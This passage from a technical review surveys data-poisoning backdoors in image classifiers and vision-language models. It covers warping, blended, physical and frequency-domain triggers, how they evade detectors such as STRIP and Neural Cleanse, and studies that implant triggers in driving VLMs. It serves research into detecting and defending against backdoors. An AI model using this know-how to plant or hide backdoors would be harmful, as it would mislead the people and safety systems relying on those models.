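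An attacker who can only alter the data has to choose a fixed set of images in advance. Later studies tested WaNet under this assumption, and its success there doesn't necessarily carry over to the original version, or vice versa. The attack success rate also rises with the warp strength s, so two studies are comparable only if they use the same s.

Pal and colleagues tested the warp on CIFAR-10 in the same set-up as the blended key, with 10% of the images poisoned. The attack success rate was 98.53%, and clean accuracy was 88.20%, nearly the same as the 88.36% of their patch-poisoned network. So a warp can produce a backdoor through ordinary training on poisoned data.

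Fewer poisoned images can also be enough to implant the backdoor. Pal and colleagues used their detection method to remove suspicious images and then trained new networks on the rest. Over three runs, the warp's success rate averaged 32.94%, with a standard deviation of 46.59 points. A spread this large is possible only if the backdoor vanished in two runs and returned with a success rate of about 99% in the third. The detection rates fit this pattern. They averaged 87.9%, and their spread implies that the method found practically all the poisoned images in two runs and missed more than a third in the other. About 1,800 warped images would then have remained in that run's training set, and these were enough to implant the backdoor even though they made up only roughly 4% of it.

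In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and examined which parts of a triggered image affect the network's output. Their method searches for a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible and replaces the rest with random noise, while leaving the output almost unchanged. The mask kept much of the main object in a clean image, but only a faint scattering of pixels in images with whole-image triggers, including the warp.

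Huang and colleagues then limited the trigger in the training images to the area under the mask, about 40% of each picture, and restored the original pixels elsewhere. They tested the resulting networks with the full trigger. The success rates of the warp and the sinusoidal signal both rose slightly. If the networks had to recognise the whole field, training on less than half of it should have lowered the warp's success rate. The simplest interpretation is that local traces are enough, which agrees with the scattered points that Neural Cleanse found after plain training. However, the small seams where warped pixels meet restored ones may have served as an additional cue.

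### The claim that no defence detects it

Nguyen and Tran wrote that none of the existing algorithms could recognise or mitigate their backdoor. With the noise mode, Neural Cleanse gave all four networks a score below its alarm threshold. Pruning idle neurons never reduced the attack success rate much below clean accuracy. The backdoored networks' Grad-CAM maps looked like those of clean networks. STRIP also failed. They explained that it blends a triggered image with another picture, which disturbs the warp, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

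The outcome was different when the attacker controlled only the training data. Pal and colleagues measured how well several methods detect the warped images in a poisoned training set, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the method looks for | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that stay the same when the image is brightened | 0.726 | 0.991 |
| The same, with a learned mask (Pal and colleagues) | 0.933 | 0.998 |
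| Low training loss | 0.844 | 0.921 |
| Stable inner activations when the image is rotated or otherwise altered | 0.412 | 0.571 |
| Predictions that stay the same when other images are blended in (STRIP) | 0.896 | 0.996 |

STRIP did well here, although blending should disturb the warp in these images too. A network that relies on crude traces may be more likely to respond to a disturbed trigger than one trained to reject disturbed triggers. The training procedures differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that STRIP's failure in 2021 was not inherent to warped images.

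In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct re-test under the original threat model, in which a user receives a finished network. They trained backdoored networks with the attackers' own code and searched for a warp that would activate the backdoor. The search needs only a few clean images and the network's outputs. For each grid size from 3 to 6, it looks for control-point shifts that make the network assign as many images as possible to one class.

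The success rate itself is a poor guide for such a search. A slightly better warp often changes no prediction, so the rate stays the same. Popovic and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth score. For each image x, let δ(x) be the probability of the candidate target class minus the highest probability of any other class. For b images, the score is

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta(x)}}$$

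An image counts for more than one half if the model predicts the target class and for less than one half otherwise. The constant λ controls how abrupt the transition is, and for very large λ the score becomes the ordinary success rate. The search starts from a random warp and changes it a little at a time. It keeps every improvement, and at first it also keeps some changes that make the warp worse, so that it does not settle too early on a poor one.

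The best warps for backdoored all-to-one networks reached average scores of 99.9% on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on GTSRB and 99.9% on MNIST. For clean networks, the averages were 28.8%, 46.9% and 48.1%. Any threshold between 49% and 99% separated the two groups without error. Two earlier methods that also need only the network's outputs, but look for patches, did far worse. One was close to guessing on all three data sets, and the other did better than that only on MNIST.

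The 2021 claim therefore applied only to the defences of its time. A defender who considers warps can find this trigger, but to use the search by Popovic and colleagues, the defender must know roughly how the attacker builds the field.

Since the search succeeded, the networks probably respond to a range of smooth fields, even after training with jittered ones. A search by small steps can succeed only if the score improves gradually on the way to a working warp, which would not happen if the networks responded only to one exact combination of 32 numbers. A high score shows that the discovered warp works, but not that it matches the attacker's.

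## Triggers in front of a real camera (2017 to 2026)

A blended key or a warping field normally exists only in an image file. An attacker who cannot edit the file has to put the trigger in front of the camera. The literature often fails to distinguish three claims about such triggers: that the trigger imitates a physical effect, as Refool's computed reflections do; that a photograph of a triggered picture still sets off the backdoor; and that a person can produce the trigger with a real object. The first claim does not imply either of the others. Wang, Chen and colleagues say digital triggers are hard to use in the physical world because visual distortion weakens them and they have no real-world counterpart.

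### Blending behind a mask

Chen and colleagues already saw in 2017 that an attacker could rarely alter every pixel of a real scene. They therefore limited the blending to the area that an accessory, such as a pair of glasses, would cover:

$$T(x)_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{i,j} + (1-\alpha)x_{i,j} & \text{where the accessory lies} \\ x_{i,j} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The accessory is opaque at α = 1. If it covers the whole image, the formula becomes the plain blend. The researchers used two pictures from the internet as keys, purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses, and pasted them onto faces in several sizes. With opaque, medium-sized glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of about 90% on DeepID.

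They then blended the glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2 and kept them opaque at test time. The purple sunglasses still worked on more than 90% of faces with 57 poisoned images. The large black frames worked on only 7.25%, and the medium frames worked on 22.13% with 115 images. With 577 images, every version worked on more than 90%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Colour may matter too. At a ratio of 0.2, a black frame only darkens a pixel by a fifth, which changes little over a dark eyebrow. A purple tint also shifts the balance of colours. Frames can still work as a trigger, since opaque ones had worked with 57 images.

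VGG-Face needed more poisoned images for the same purple sunglasses, as it had for Hello Kitty. Opaque sunglasses reached 86.30% with 115 poisoned images, and faded ones reached 85.44% with 577.

### Five people with real glasses

All of those faces were composites. For a physical test, Chen and colleagues used two ordinary pairs of glasses, red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses. They photographed each of five friends from five angles in each pair, which gave 50 unedited photographs.

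They held out one person at a time, so the network never saw the test person's face during training. For each pair of glasses, they poisoned the training data with 20 photographs of the other four people and up to 180 composites, made by blending a picture of the same glasses into faces from the YouTube collection. Each success rate is based on five photographs, so it can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

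With the sunglasses, poisoning with 20 photographs and 20 composites was enough to make DeepID assign all five pictures of two of the people to the target. For the other three people, at least one picture failed even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less effective. With 80 poisoned images, at least one of each person's five pictures succeeded, a modest result that is still serious for a security system if an attacker can try several poses. Some successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

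The faded version of the attack worked without composites in at least one case, although Chen and colleagues write that it needed both composites and real photographs. On VGG-Face, all five pictures of one person in reading glasses succeeded after training with 20 poisoned images, which must have been the 20 real photographs alone.

The network may also have learned cues other than the glasses. The real poisoned photographs were probably taken with the same camera as the test photographs, and perhaps in the same setting, while none of the YouTube pictures were. The friends were presumably not in the training set, so the network had no correct name to assign them instead of the target's. Photographs of the same friends without glasses would have been the obvious control. Chen and colleagues report 0% for wrong keys in this test too, but do not describe the pictures they used.

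### Photographs of a screen

A warping trigger cannot be worn as an accessory, so Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 49 of the clean images correctly (98%) and assigned 48 of the warped ones to the target class (96%). With only 50 warped images, the true attack success rate on such photographs could plausibly lie between about 87% and 99%.

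This is good evidence that a faint warp can survive the camera. It also suggests that softness alone did not set off the backdoor. Photographing a screen and shrinking the result to the network's input size probably softens clean images as well as warped ones, so if softness were enough, many of the clean photographs should have been classified as the target class, and at most one was.

However, the attacker had warped the files before they reached the screen. A flat screen has no depth, supplies its own light and shows the whole image at once, with the warp in the right place relative to the frame. The test therefore covers an attacker who can hold a picture in front of a camera, but not a real car in a street, where someone would have to bend the light on its way to the lens. Nguyen and Tran describe some of the capturing conditions as extreme, but give no separate results for different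 distances or angles.

### Seven objects on ten faces

The largest of these physical tests is *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, in which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. In 535 photographs the volunteers wore no trigger, and in the other 2,670 they wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. The researchers took both the clean and the triggered pictures with the same phone, indoors and outdoors, so differences between cameras could not distinguish the two sets.

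The attack is dirty-label and data-only. The researchers took three networks that already recognised faces and retrained only the last two layers on the volunteers. Triggered photographs made up 25% of the training set, or about 143 pictures alongside 428 clean ones. In a second experiment with VGG16, they added 65 public figures to the data, but the attacker could poison only the ten volunteers' photographs.

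| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Lowest clean accuracy of the three | VGG16 with 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
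| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63% | not reported |

The columns named after networks give attack success rates. The rates for ten people are slightly too high because the test photographs evidently included the target person, and even networks without a backdoor scored about 10%. Without the target's photographs, the 69% for earrings would be roughly 66%. The 75-person test avoids this problem because the target was always one of the public figures.

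Ordinary objects can work as triggers, but earrings did badly, which Wenger and colleagues traced to where they sit on the head. Using digital composites, they moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, and the success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered the rate from 99% to 81%, and putting a bandana there lowered it from 98% to 72%. Heat maps showed that the networks relied mainly on facial features, whether or not the person wore earrings.

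Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers off the face fail. With DenseNet, however, sunglasses on the neck had a success rate of 100% and a bandana 95%, while clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. These networks also often classified clean faces as the target. The researchers believe that, without a usable trigger, a network links some facial features from the poisoned photographs to the target's name. A high attack success rate can then reflect a general bias towards one person more than a response to the object.

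An attacker using sunglasses or bandanas as triggers did not need training photographs of people wearing them. Wenger and colleagues photographed the objects against a blank background, pasted them onto clean portraits and trained on the composites. Real people wearing the real objects then set off the backdoor about as often as composites did. Chen and colleagues had found composites insufficient, but they faded the objects to 20%, used a network, DeepID, that took much smaller images, and tested on a person the network had not seen in training. Wenger and colleagues also shifted, mirrored and rotated their training images at random, which exposes a network to some of the variation a camera produces.

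A smaller test with household objects is weaker evidence. The trigger was a yellow smiley sticker, and the success rate settled at about 90%. The clean images came from ImageNet, but the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The network could therefore have recognised the change of camera or background instead of the sticker.

### How specific the learned object is

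People may activate a backdoor with a physical trigger by accident if they wear something similar, a weakness that computed patterns mostly lack. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and headbands. More than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They set off the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

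The reason was in the clean photographs. Three of the ten volunteers normally wore glasses, so the training set contained glasses with correct labels. After the researchers removed these three people and trained again, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the 26 accessories rose above 50%. The poisoned photographs were the same kind as before, but without clean photographs of people in glasses, nothing in the training set taught the network to distinguish the chosen sunglasses from any other object on a face.

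Correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas reduced the false alarms in the bandana networks, though some remained. With warps, correctly labelled images with jittered fields similarly made the network more selective. The same effect may explain the 0% for wrong glasses in the work of Chen and colleagues, since their large collection of faces probably contains many ordinary glasses.

Some earlier detection methods worked poorly on these objects. STRIP detected 11% to 41% of the triggered photographs, depending on the object. Wenger and colleagues explain that a bandana or a tattoo becomes hard to see once STRIP blends the photograph with another. They also compared the activations of individual neurons on clean and triggered photographs and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. The network apparently processed the objects with many of the neurons it used for ordinary faces.

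Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, proposed a method for identifying the object that triggers a backdoored network, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct object was among the method's first five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Distance, angle, blur and compression

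Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how fragile a fixed trigger is. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-grey square in one corner as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, but brightening them had little effect. The rate fell to about 1% when they mirrored the whole test image, and to less than 2% when they shrank the image by four pixels and padded the edges at random.

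This is partly because they cropped the training images at random before adding the square, so the object in the picture moved around but the trigger never did. For a second set of networks, they mirrored and shrank the poisoned images at random after adding the square, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100% under all of the same changes. The fragility therefore came from the training data, and the network could learn to recognize a patch that moves.

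Li and colleagues then printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The networks trained with a moving square classified every photograph as "deer", the target class, while those trained with a fixed square classified none that way. Li and colleagues do not give the number of photographs. In the longer version of the study, they also mapped the pixels that most affected the output. For the fixed square, these pixels lay on the trigger in unaltered test images but mainly on the object in mirrored or shrunken ones.

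The study's "Blended Attack" failed in the same way, but its trigger was the same small square, blended at a ratio of 0.2, rather than a second picture over the whole image. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether whole-image keys are equally sensitive to position.

For a whole-image wave, one can at least calculate the effect of a shift on the simple weighted-sum detector. If the wave moves sideways by d pixels in an image m pixels wide, its contribution to the sum changes by a factor of

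$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f d}{m}\right)$$

On a 32-pixel image with f = 6, a shift of one pixel leaves 38% of the contribution, and a shift of two pixels makes it negative, so the wave lowers the target's score. A convolutional network may be less sensitive to shifts, because its filters can respond to stripes anywhere in the image. Distance is a stricter limit because six cycles need at least 12 pixels. If a sign spans fewer than that in the photograph, the stripes are lost, and enlarging the picture cannot restore them. The one-pixel checkerboard would disappear at a much shorter distance, while the broad shapes of a cartoon would remain visible from farther away.

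Wenger and colleagues tested blur, compression and noise on their real photographs, but added these defects by computer. Sunglasses and bandanas, the two largest objects, kept a high success rate even when the defects noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, the success rate fell roughly in step with clean accuracy. As image quality drops, a large, coarse object evidently stays recognizable for about as long as the face does.

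They also used another phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana, in a setting that did not appear in the training data, and took stills of faces from the video. The attack succeeded on 95% of these stills. This tests real conditions better than the computed defects do, though it covers only one object.

### Reflections and ink on the road

Cars seem a natural setting for reflections, since cameras often look through glass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, applied reflection triggers to models that answer questions about images. They used DriveLM, a data set that pairs questions about traffic with images from six cameras around a car, and added computed reflections of people, birds and four kinds of vehicle to the front-camera images in 10% of the training examples. The attack aims to delay the correct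 answer by putting a long, irrelevant opening before it, either a funny story or a message about a model update.

The fine-tuned models were Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, and LLaMA-Adapter, with 7 billion. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the irrelevant opening.

| Model | Added opening | Lowest of six reflections | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Story | 0.00% | 21.53% | 5.3% |
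| Qwen2-VL | Update message | 12.28% | 45.79% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | Story | 13.37% | 28.05% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | Update message | 21.65% | 42.91% | 33.9% |

These rates are far below those of the image classifiers, and no combination worked even half the time. Faint reflections can't fully explain this, because success also depended on the text the model had to produce. With a reflected person, Qwen2-VL never produced the story but produced the update message 35.66% of the time. The delay was also modest in the one example with figures, where a reflected motorbike lengthened LLaMA-Adapter's answers from an average of 176.7 words to 228.8. Liu, Wang and colleagues infer the delay from the number of words.

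All the reflections in these results were composites, and the same kind of reflection appeared in training and testing. On a real windscreen, reflections slide and change shape as the car turns, and they occur even when no attacker is present. The study supports the claim that a trigger can imitate a physical effect, but it does not settle the other two claims.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes Refool's reflections as a digital trigger. Its own trigger is fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, visible only under ultraviolet light, when it looks like a small piece of graffiti. The attacker controls the training. Most of the training pictures are again composites, but Yuan and colleagues made them from photographs of the glowing ink at different distances and under different light, and generated intermediate versions by computer. They report that the ink worked on real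 signs, against both object detectors and models that answer in words, and that it still worked when the surroundings changed. The training had included many appearances of the trigger before the network was tested on real signs, much as the printed CIFAR-10 images worked only after training with a moving square.

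## The triggers as spatial frequencies (2021 to 2026)

Fine stripes and the broad shapes of a cartoon differ in spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the image. From 2021, researchers used spatial frequencies to look for poisoned images and, soon after, to define new triggers.

### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a row of N pixels as a sum of N cosine waves. If x_j is the pixel in column j, the strength of wave k is

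$$D_k = w_k \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_j \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(j+\frac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

with w_0 = √(1/N) and w_k = √(2/N) for all other waves. Wave 0 is constant and measures overall brightness. Wave k makes k/2 cycles across the row, so higher numbers mean finer detail. The strengths, or coefficients, hold exactly the same information as the pixels, and their squares add up to the same total. The table shows them for a smooth row of four pixels and for two changes that a trigger might make to it.

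| Row | Wave 0 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope: 100, 110, 130, 140 | 240.0 | −31.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Fine stripes: +10, −10, +10, −10 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| One-pixel patch: 0, 0, 0, +40 | 20.0 | −26.1 | 20.0 | −10.8 |

A negative number means the wave is upside down. The slope consists almost entirely of waves 0 and 1, and the stripes mostly of wave 3. The patch needs all four waves, because only a mixture of slow and fast waves can cancel everywhere except at one spot. The transform is linear, so adding the stripes to the slope adds their coefficients. Wave 3's coefficient then rises from 2.2 to 20.7, more than nine times its original strength, although no pixel has changed by more than 10 levels.

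For a whole image, the transform runs along both rows and columns, so each coefficient has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Brightness in photographs mostly changes gradually, so low frequencies dominate. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites older measurements in which the average spectrum falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Even a weak trigger can therefore stand out at high frequencies. The checkerboard of Yang and colleagues alternates at every pixel, which is the highest frequency an image can contain.

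### Why patches and blends leave traces

Zeng and colleagues compared the average spectra of clean and triggered images, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig. They examined eight triggers, including a white patch, a blended Hello Kitty image, a watermark and faint noise whose total size was limited. All eight added strong high-frequency components, and they found the same on two traffic-sign datasets.

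Zeng and colleagues give a different cause for each type. A patch is small and has sharp edges, so it spreads over the whole spectrum like the single pixel in the table. The noise already consists of rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Faces altered by a generative network carry traces of upsampling, the step in which the network enlarges a small internal image. Blending mixes two unrelated pictures, which can make neighbouring pixels vary more. Suppose two neighbouring pixels of sky both have the value 150, and the key has an outline there with values of 50 and 250. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the pixels become 130 and 170, so an edge appears where there was none.

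However, blending also fades the photograph's own edges. Let X² be the photograph's average squared strength at some frequency, and K² the key's. If the two pictures are unrelated, the blend has an average squared strength of

$$(1-\alpha)^2 X^2 + \alpha^2 K^2$$

This exceeds X² only if K²/X² is greater than (2 − α)/α, which is 9 at a blend ratio of 0.2. Two pictures with equally strong detail would give 0.68 X², a drop of about a third. Mixing unrelated pictures therefore does not by itself explain the trace. The key must also have much stronger fine detail than the photograph, which a cartoon with hard outlines may well have. Alternatively, the program may add the key without fading the photograph. Zeng and colleagues say only that the attack applies the key with a small weight.

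### A detector that sees only the image

Zeng and colleagues then trained a small network to tell clean images from altered ones by their cosine coefficients. They made the altered images by adding white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. None of the triggers in the later test appeared in training, but the alterations used in training imitated the way attackers insert triggers, and the faint second picture is very similar to a blended key.

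Across 20 combinations of trigger and data set, the detector found 98.50% of the triggered images on average. It found 96.30% of the blended images from CIFAR-10, while a detector that received pixels found 30.90%. The transform puts fine detail from anywhere in the picture into the same few coefficients, although it adds no information. On images more than 160 pixels wide, a simple weighted sum of the coefficients was enough to detect the triggers.

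The detector transferred less well to other data sets. The table shows its results for blended images. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, using the fact that half of the test images were clean. TSRD is a Chinese collection of traffic signs, and "adjusted" means the detector was trained further on 100 clean images from the new data set and 100 altered copies.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Blended images flagged | Clean images flagged |
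|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 99.43% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.18% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | GTSRB | 45.67% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 86.41% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | TSRD | 92.01% | 24.8% |

Without adjustment, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged most of the clean traffic signs in GTSRB, so its high detection rates on that data set mean little. It had learned the normal spectrum of CIFAR-10 images, and traffic signs, with their hard edges and lettering, have different spectra. After adjustment, it detected at least 95% of GTSRB images with each trigger except the blended one, on which it did poorly. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor result to differences between the data sets.

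### Waves, reflections and warps

The tests left out the sinusoidal signal, the reflection and the warp, but their formulas suggest what each should do to the spectrum.

The sinusoid should occupy a narrow band. On a 32-pixel image, six cycles correspond to wave 12, with waves numbered from 0 to 31. Every row is the same, so only coefficients with a vertical frequency of zero change. The signal is a sine and the transform uses cosines, so some of the signal spreads to neighbouring waves, but about 87% of its squared strength falls on waves 11, 12 and 13. Only three of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel therefore change much, and none is a high frequency.

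A reflection adds the spectrum of a second scene without fading the first. A sharp reflection should strengthen fine detail somewhat, while an out-of-focus one should be mostly smooth. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels keeps 84% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, 6% if it repeats every 8 pixels, and practically nothing if it repeats every 4.

A warp should have the opposite effect to a patch, because interpolation weakens the finest detail.

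Two later studies ran Zeng and colleagues' detector on some of these triggers. Huang and colleagues report a score for CIFAR-10, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports only the share of triggered images that the detector flagged.

| Trigger | Score, Huang and colleagues | Share flagged, Gao, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
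| Patch | 0.923 | 91.72% |
| Blended pattern | 0.807 | 96.41% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 0.630 | not tested |
| Reflection | not tested | not tested |
| Warping field | 0.963 | 68.95% |

The low score for the sinusoid fits the reasoning, because nothing in the detector's training resembled a narrow band. The sinusoid still leaves a trace in the spectrum. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and found that the sinusoid disturbed them more than triggers defined by frequency did. A detector trained on waves would probably find the sinusoid easily.

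The results for the warp are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' score for the warp is the highest in the table, although most of the practice alterations added detail and the detector might have been expected to pass a slightly softened image as clean. It may have learned something about lost detail from the drawn shadows, which reduce contrast. Neither study reports whether the warped images had lost high-frequency strength, so the scores show that the warp leaves a trace but not whether it adds or removes high frequencies. The two studies also rank the blend and the warp in opposite order. Different trigger strengths may explain this. The shares in the last column are hard to judge without the share of clean images flagged.

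The reflection remains the least measured of the four triggers. Qiao and colleagues show how it changes the spectrum of an example image but don't quantify the change. Their reflections were also much stronger than the 2020 originals. Their image-quality scores imply that a typical CIFAR-10 pixel changed by about 31 levels, compared with about 9 in the original measurements, so the original triggers should change the spectrum much less.

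### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues next asked whether a trigger could work without high frequencies. They first passed random patches and natural pictures through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and used the results as triggers on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for an unpoisoned network.

The drop in clean accuracy suggests that simple filtering worked poorly because a filtered patch resembles the soft bright areas common in photographs. The network then has trouble telling poisoned images from ordinary ones, and the false labels interfere with its normal training. Barni and colleagues met a similar problem when they added a gradual brightness ramp to traffic signs.

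The better method starts from a trained network and an empty trigger. For each image, it computes a small change that would push the network towards a target class, filters that change and adds it to the trigger. It repeats this until the trigger misleads the network often enough. With 10% of the images poisoned, the trigger had a success rate of 97.25%, and clean accuracy was 84.54%. The success rate reached about 95% within the first pass through the data, when the network still misclassified over 70% of its training images.

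Part of that speed may have little to do with the backdoor. The pattern already misleads a clean network, much like an adversarial example that works on many images. The program then picks as its target the class that network most often assigns to the misled images. The filtered patches were not optimised to mislead a network, so the comparison with them changes two things at once.

The original detector scored 0.513 on smooth triggers in Huang and colleagues' test, which is close to guessing. When Zeng and colleagues retrained it on a filtered patch, it recognised that patch but no other smooth trigger. They then retrained it on their optimised trigger, and it detected 89.37% of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. They found that images with the optimised trigger lay closest to clean ones in the detector's last layer, so a boundary that separated them from clean images also separated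 the more obvious cases.

### Triggers defined by their frequencies

An attacker can also define the trigger directly as a change to a few frequency coefficients. The best-known example is FTrojan, from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021). According to *WPDA* (2024), it alters medium and high frequencies in the image's colour information. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) explains that this approach is appealing because a change at one frequency spreads over the whole picture, and people can hardly see it if it is small enough. On a 32-pixel image, raising one coefficient by 50 changes no pixel by more than about 3 levels.

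A second group of triggers uses the Fourier transform, which gives every frequency an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). The phases carry most of a picture's layout, so FIBA, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022 for medical images, keeps them and mixes in some low-frequency amplitudes from another picture. *FreqDoor* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. It transfers selected amplitudes from a trigger picture during fine-tuning and pairs the altered images with the attacker's chosen response. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, lists low-frequency triggers as a particular challenge for detectors that filter images or try to visualise the trigger.

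In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) chose the trigger's frequencies by experiment. They added a faint wave of one frequency to clean images, counted a clean network's errors, and repeated this for every frequency to map the network's sensitivity. They then put the trigger into the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive, about 10% of the total for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 1% of the training set gave a success rate of 99.44%.

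Results in their supplement cast doubt on how much the choice mattered. With 0.4% of the images poisoned, the frequencies to which the ResNet-18 was most sensitive gave a success rate of 85.05%. Frequencies and strengths chosen for three other networks gave between 93% and 96% on the ResNet-18. The frequencies that most easily disturb a clean network are therefore not necessarily the ones it learns best as triggers, although the strengths also differed.

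### What the classifier uses

A separate detector can find a trace of the trigger in the spectrum even if the backdoor doesn't depend on that trace. The detector can use any difference between clean and triggered images, while training favors only the differences that help the classifier predict the labels.

Huang and colleagues' results show that classifiers can respond to triggers that a frequency detector hardly picks up. Their own method, which looks for the few pixels that the classifier needs, scored 0.969 at identifying images with the sinusoid, compared with 0.630 for the frequency detector. For the smooth trigger, the scores were 0.911 and 0.513. Conversely, the jittered images that Nguyen and Tran added to the training of their warping attack contain interpolation traces, but the trained network classified them correctly.

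Removing some frequencies from the test images is a more direct check. Qiao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a patch, FTrojan and two triggers from the same automatic search, one limited to the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum and the other free to use any frequency. The table gives attack success rates.

| Treatment of the test image | Patch | FTrojan | Low-frequency trigger | Trigger from any frequency |
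|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.78% | 99.82% | 99.88% | 99.73% |
| Even blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 15.11% | 6.47% | 98.52% | 7.81% |
| Adaptive (Wiener) filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 96.02% | 10.54% | 98.22% | 6.93% |
| JPEG compression, quality 90% | 97.85% | 9.36% | 89.75% | 9.54% |

Blurring was almost certain to stop FTrojan, because removing its frequencies removes most of the trigger. The patch result is more informative, since a patch also has a coarse part that survives blurring. The adaptive filter smooths flat areas more than areas of strong contrast, so it left the patch largely intact, and the backdoor still worked. The even blur softened the patch and stopped the backdoor, which suggests that the network relied on the patch's sharpness or full contrast. However, this blur was severe enough to reduce clean accuracy from 92% to 66%. The effect of compression varies between studies, and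 Hammoud and Ghanem still measured a success rate of 82.05% for FTrojan after JPEG compression. Qiao and colleagues' filtering test did not include blended keys, reflections or warps, although these also have coarse and fine parts that filtering could separate.

Other methods measure the network's sensitivity to different frequencies. Hammoud and Ghanem found that training with a patch or a blended key changed the map of this sensitivity considerably. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) used gradients to find the frequencies that most affected each prediction. In networks with FTrojan, FIBA or a similar backdoor, these frequencies shifted sharply when the trigger was present. A later edition of *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes a comparable map of how much each frequency contributes to a prediction.

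Spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions first, doesn't imply that networks will ignore fine triggers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes the frequency of the learned function, which is how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, from the frequency of the image, which describes the pattern in the picture. For example, a weighted sum that detects a one-pixel checkerboard is a very simple, smooth function of the pixels, even though the checkerboard is the finest pattern possible.

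Clean classifiers also depend on particular frequencies. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searches for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class, starting with broad regions of the spectrum and narrowing them down. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks where texture matters more than shape, networks relied on low frequencies even though higher ones predicted the class better. Accuracy rose by up to 10% when the researchers removed the low frequencies from both training and test images. A backdoored network could likewise fail to use a trace that a separate detector finds easily.

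## From one target class to many (2017 to 2026)

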